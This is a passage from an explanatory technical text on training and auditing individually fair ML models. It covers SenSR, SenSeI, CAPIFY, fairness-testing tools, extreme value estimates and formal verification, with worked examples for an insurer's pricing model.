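Some training methods run a new search around each person that can change other features along with the sensitive attribute. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) introduces one called SenSR, which doesn't need a causal generator. The user supplies a *fair metric*, a distance between people that ignores differences in certain sensitive directions. For the Adult census records, these directions are gender, race and the combination of other features that best predicts gender in a logistic regression.

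For a person with features xᵢ and outcome yᵢ, the search looks for the features x that maximise

$$\ell\big(h(x),y_i\big)-\gamma\,d(x,x_i)^2,$$

where d is the fair metric and γ is the cost of moving away from the real person. Training raises γ when the average squared distance exceeds a budget and lowers it when there is budget left. The predictor then trains on the worst features found. This is expensive, because on Adult the search takes 40 gradient steps per batch for movements outside the sensitive directions, in addition to the steps along them.

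For a range of ages, the causal model generates one version of a driver per age, with the car and mileage it predicts for that age. SenSR searches a wider set, allowing movement in the sensitive directions without penalty and small movements in all other directions. If the sensitive direction combines age and horsepower in a fixed ratio, the search can make the driver older and the car more powerful without adjusting the mileage. SenSR avoids errors in the causal graph, but it may train the predictor on people who could not exist.

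SenSR measures the error against the real outcome, not the difference between two predictions. *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) uses this difference as a separate penalty, much like the gap. Its search limits the average distance moved, so it can move some people further than others. If the largest average difference it could find is δ, at most a share δ/τ of people can have a difference of τ or more within the distance budget. For example, with a δ of €5, up to 10% of people could still have a difference of €50 or more.

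They also prove that this average, measured on a sample, approaches its population value as the sample grows, so that a user can certify a trained model. The error bound is very loose for ordinary datasets. If the largest possible distance and the largest possible difference are both 1 and the distance budget is 0.1, one term of the bound is 480/√n for n people. That term is 4.8 for 10,000 people, although no difference can exceed 1, and it falls to 0.1 only with about 23 million people. The certificate also requires the true maximum, which gradient steps may not find.

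The table compares methods on Adult. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for high and low earners. The last two columns show how often the decision stays the same when only the named characteristics change.

| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Gender and race | Husband or wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 86.5% | 84.8% |
| Sensitive directions removed from the data | 82.7% | 100% | 86.8% |
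| SenSR | 78.9% | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| SenSeI | 76.8% | 96.3% | 94.5% |

Removing the sensitive directions is enough to stop gender and race from changing the decision directly, and it barely lowers accuracy. The searches do much better than removal when "husband" changes to "wife", which the fair metric doesn't list as a sensitive direction, but they lower accuracy by four to six points. None of these tests regenerates the person's other features.

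Yurochkin and Sun also compare SenSeI's search with random sampling. In a task of detecting toxic comments, the random method replaces an identity word such as "gay" with a random one from a list and penalises the change in output. The share of comments classified the same way with all 50 identity words was 62.1% after ordinary training, 76.3% with random replacement and 77.3% with SenSeI. The last two differ by much less than the reported uncertainty of four to five points. SenSeI can also alter comments that contain no identity word, so even this small advantage may not come from searching for the worst case. Similarly, in the comparison by Grari and colleagues, most of the benefit came from adding any penalty at all.

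### Small changes around every counterfactual

*Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) combines a causal model with a search around each person. The method first generates the person's counterfactual for each sensitive value, then surrounds each one with a small ball of similar people. With a radius of zero, the search covers only the counterfactuals, one for each sensitive value. With a larger radius, it also covers a 20-year-old whose car is slightly more powerful than the one the generator produced. This could make training less sensitive to small errors in the generator.

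They tried two ways of training on this set. One searches the set with gradient steps for the point with the largest loss. The other, CAPIFY, lists the counterfactuals, penalises the largest loss among them, and adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes near the person. The table shows the share of people for whom some counterfactual gets a different decision, so lower is better.

| Data | Ordinary training | Gradient search | CAPIFY |
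|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18% | 18% | 3% |
| COMPAS (criminal defendants) | 17% | 10% | 1% |
| Simulated, linear | 43% | 90% | 15% |
| Simulated, nonlinear | 54% | 46% | 36% |
| Loan (partly simulated) | 35% | 26% | 22% |

Listing the counterfactuals worked better than the gradient search in every row, and on the linear data the search produced a much less fair classifier than ordinary training did. CAPIFY was slightly less accurate than ordinary training. Ehyaei and colleagues write that their theory also covers continuous sensitive attributes, but they test only discrete ones, for which the counterfactuals can be listed. They acknowledge that the resulting classifier is not guaranteed to be fair. On the nonlinear data, more than a third of people still have a counterfactual with a different decision.

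### Why the training search should not be the only judge

A sampler that missed a large gap during training will probably miss it again in an audit, so a low unfairness score from that sampler is weak evidence that the predictor is fair.

Yurochkin and colleagues found a similar effect with a classifier that labels words as positive or negative. A person's name should not affect the label, but after ordinary training the average scores of typical Black and white American names differed by 7.01. SenSR reduced this difference to 0.30 when it learned the sensitive directions from a list of New York baby names, and to 0.11 when it learned them from the same 94 names used in the evaluation. Yurochkin and colleagues then compared the scores of two sentences, one about going out for Italian food and one about going out for Mexican food. The scores differed by 1.11 in the version trained on the evaluation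 names and by only 0.23 in the other, a result they call fairness over-fitting.

An audit should therefore use people outside the training data, new random draws and at least one search method that training did not use. It can also use the training sampler. If the sampler finds a large gap for a plausible counterfactual, that counts against the predictor, but its failure to find one is weak evidence of fairness.

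### Tools that invent the person as well

An audit of existing customers can miss unfairness that affects only future customers. Software engineers have built test generators that search over a person's other features as well as the sensitive attribute. These generators usually look for a *discriminatory instance*, a record whose yes-or-no decision flips when only the sensitive attribute changes.

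*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes ADF, a tool that starts from a seed record and checks whether changing the sensitive attribute flips the decision. If it does not, ADF uses the gradient to alter the record and tries again. *MAFT* (2024) estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, so an outside auditor can use it without seeing the model's parameters. In its experiments, MAFT starts from 1,000 records and generates 1,000 neighbours of each discriminatory instance it finds, up to a million in total. It finds clearly more discriminatory instances than ADF and about as many as the best tool with full access to the network.

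These counts are a poor substitute for the worst gap. A thousand neighbours of one record may all show the same fault. With a threshold of 0.5, a change in score from 0.49 to 0.51 flips a decision, but a change from 0.55 to 0.95 does not. An insurer should keep the search but use it to look for large price differences instead of flipped decisions. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey, lists at least one search-based tool for models that predict numbers.

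The invented people may also be unrealistic. *Latent Imitator* (2023) argues that earlier tools do not guarantee realistic records, and proposes searching the latent space of a generative model near the decision boundary. The test also requires each record to remain realistic when its sensitive value is changed.

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) adds some causal knowledge to existing generators. Its framework, CausalFT, infers a causal graph from the data and picks the feature that the sensitive attribute affects most strongly. The two records in a pair may then differ in both the sensitive attribute and that feature, such as age and marital status, while the generator varies everything else.

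CausalFT improved the original generator in 1,209 of 1,296 combinations of datasets, models, generators and measures (93%), and took at most about 270 extra seconds. It beat a method that picks the feature by correlation in 64% of the combinations. Part of the improvement over the original generators may come from the looser definition of discrimination. If a single 23-year-old and a married 60-year-old get different decisions, the pair counts as discriminatory even if marital status alone explains the difference. The second record's marital status is random, not what a causal model would predict for that person at 60. An insurer with a working generator can do better by regenerating every feature that age affects.

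### Clusters of different outcomes

A pair of records can show that a model treats two versions of a person differently, but not how much its scores vary across all the versions. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps a person's non-sensitive features fixed, runs the network on every combination of sensitive values, and counts the distinct score levels, where scores are distinct if they differ by more than 0.05. Its tool, HyFair, first uses a mathematical solver to find one pair with different scores. It then searches for four hours for the person with the most levels, using simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local maximum.

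On one census network, HyFair found an average of 2,245 discriminatory inputs, of which only about four reached the maximum of 19 levels. An auditor who stopped at the first failure would almost certainly have missed these worst cases. If the levels are equal intervals of 0.05, a person with 19 levels has scores that span at least 0.85.

The number of levels doesn't measure the worst gap. A person whose score is 0.02 for half the sensitive values and 0.98 for the rest has only two levels but a gap of 0.96. The count is better used as a second number, to show whether a large gap comes from one consistent difference or from erratic treatment.

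An auditor who finds many failures also has to explain where they occur. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) train decision trees to separate the people a model treats unfairly from the rest. In a simulated hiring program, 2,250 of 30,000 applicants got a different decision when their ethnicity changed and the program adjusted their college rank to match. The tree produced 97 rules that covered 98% of these cases. One rule covered 301 applicants with middling college ranks and 12 to 15 years of experience.

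Such rules can send an affected case to a human reviewer or change the decision. In neural networks, they reduced discriminatory decisions by 40 to 70%. They cover only the kinds of failure that the search found, so they are a useful stopgap while the insurer corrects the model.

### Estimating gaps beyond the largest one found

Engineers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate, for example, the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025) apply it in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* to the change in a model's score when someone's race, sex or age group changes. They measure the change for everyone in a group, keep the 50 largest values, and fit a distribution for extremes to them. If there are too few suitable cases, a generative model supplies more people like those in the group. The result is a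 *return level*, the largest change to expect in a given number of future decisions.

For a neural network trained on the census data, changing race improved the score by 0.03 on average for Black people and worsened it by 0.04 for white people. The return levels for the next 1,000 decisions were 0.42 for Black people and 0.14 for white people, so some Black people face a much larger disadvantage than the average suggests. The fitted tail was suitable for such estimates in 76 (95%) of 80 combinations of models, data and groups.

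Reducing average unfairness can increase worst-case unfairness. A standard correction method lowered a group measure of unfairness from 0.05 to 0.02 but raised the return levels for 1,000 decisions to 0.80 for Black people and 0.93 for white people. Monjezi and colleagues report that four such methods increased worst-case unfairness in 35% of cases.

Their main measure, the difference between the two groups' typical extremes, can be misleading. In this example it fell from 0.13 to about 0.08, which makes the correction look like an improvement even though the extremes became far larger for both groups. An insurer should look at each group's return level rather than the difference between them.

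If its shape ξ is negative, the fitted distribution also implies an upper limit on the change, μ + σ/|ξ|, where μ is the location and σ is the scale. For white people in the original network, the limit is 0.15 + 0.03/0.08, or about 0.53. For Black people, it is 0.28 + 0.08/0.08 = 1.28, which is uninformative because a score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1.

The larger problem for an insurer is that these estimates assume the unseen extremes continue the pattern of the largest observed values. A smooth increase in price with age fits this assumption well. But a €70 surcharge at a few combinations that were never drawn is not among the 50 largest values, so it cannot affect the estimate.

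### What the audit report should contain

The report should separate the results of uniform draws, which can estimate what share of the sensitive space has large gaps, from those of directed searches, which are better at finding large gaps but cannot show how common they are. A practical procedure has five steps.

1. Choose customers from outside the training data, and fix the attribute ranges, the number of draws and the price difference that counts as a violation.
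2. Make the uniform draws and calculate the mean gap and the 95th and 99th percentiles of all gaps.
3. Find each customer's largest gap and report the percentiles of these too.
4. Run a directed search, such as a grid or gradient ascent from the best draws, and add the largest gap it finds.
5. State the method and budget of every search, including those that found nothing, and which worst cases passed the plausibility checks.

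Suppose that, for every customer, a price model adds €70 in 0.1% of the sensitive space and nothing elsewhere. The table shows the expected results, in squared euros, for 1,000 customers with 1,000 uniform draws each.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean gap | 4.9 |
| 95th and 99th percentiles of all gaps | 0 and 0 |
| Customers with a violation above €50 | about 632 of 1,000 |
| 95th percentile of the customers' largest gaps | 4,900 |
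| Largest gap found | 4,900 |

The mean and percentiles of all gaps look excellent, so reporting only those would miss the surcharge. The number of draws also matters. With ten draws per customer, only about ten customers would show a violation, although the model treats all customers alike.

If a customer has no violation in 1,000 independent uniform draws, the insurer can still bound the share p of the sensitive space where violations occur. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

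$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003.$$

With 95% confidence, violations therefore occupy at most about 0.3% of the space for that customer. With three attributes of 50 values each, this is about 374 of the 125,000 combinations. The calculation doesn't apply to the points of a gradient search, because they are not independent uniform draws. If the 1,000 draws come from 1,000 customers with one draw each, the model could still overcharge about three customers in a thousand at every combination.

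The bound does not limit how large a violation could be. A surcharge of €51 and one of €5,000 are equally compatible with 1,000 clean draws if they are rare enough. To limit the size, the insurer needs to know something about the price model. If one step in any attribute changes the price by at most €10, a difference of more than €170 would mean that at least 455 combinations have violations above €50, even if the largest violation is in a corner of the space. That is more than the 374 consistent with the draws, so €170 is an upper limit with the same confidence.

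### What a proof can cover

Formal verification can establish a limit on the gap for every input in a declared range, including those that no search would try. Akash and colleagues (2025) give a solver two copies of the same network. The copies receive inputs that differ only in the sensitive features, and the solver looks for the inputs that make their outputs differ most. If the true maximum difference is at most 0.05, the network passes for everyone in the range.

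The solver has to account for whether each unit in the network is on or off, so the number of possible patterns grows very quickly with the network's size. The 20 networks tested had only 10 to 318 units, and the solver had a limit of 100 seconds. If it runs out of time, it neither proves fairness nor finds a violation.

Their results also show why an auditor should check a certificate. They describe two networks as certified fair, but their table lists violations that Fairify, an earlier verification tool, had found in both. The two results cannot both be right for the same property and inputs. The tools may have used slightly different definitions, or the solver may have stopped without a proof. A random search on a certified model takes little compute and can catch such a contradiction.

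The proof also covers only the test the user specifies. This test changes the sensitive attributes but keeps the car and mileage fixed, so a model that charges by age, using the choice of car as a proxy, could pass. Including the generator in the proof would fix this, but the proof would then depend on the generator being right.

Finding the exact largest gap should be practical for one driver and one continuous attribute. If the generator and the price model use only units that switch between two straight lines, and the driver's code and noise are fixed, the graph of price against age is made of straight segments. The largest gap must be at the end of a segment, so the insurer can find it by calculating the gap at each of those ages.
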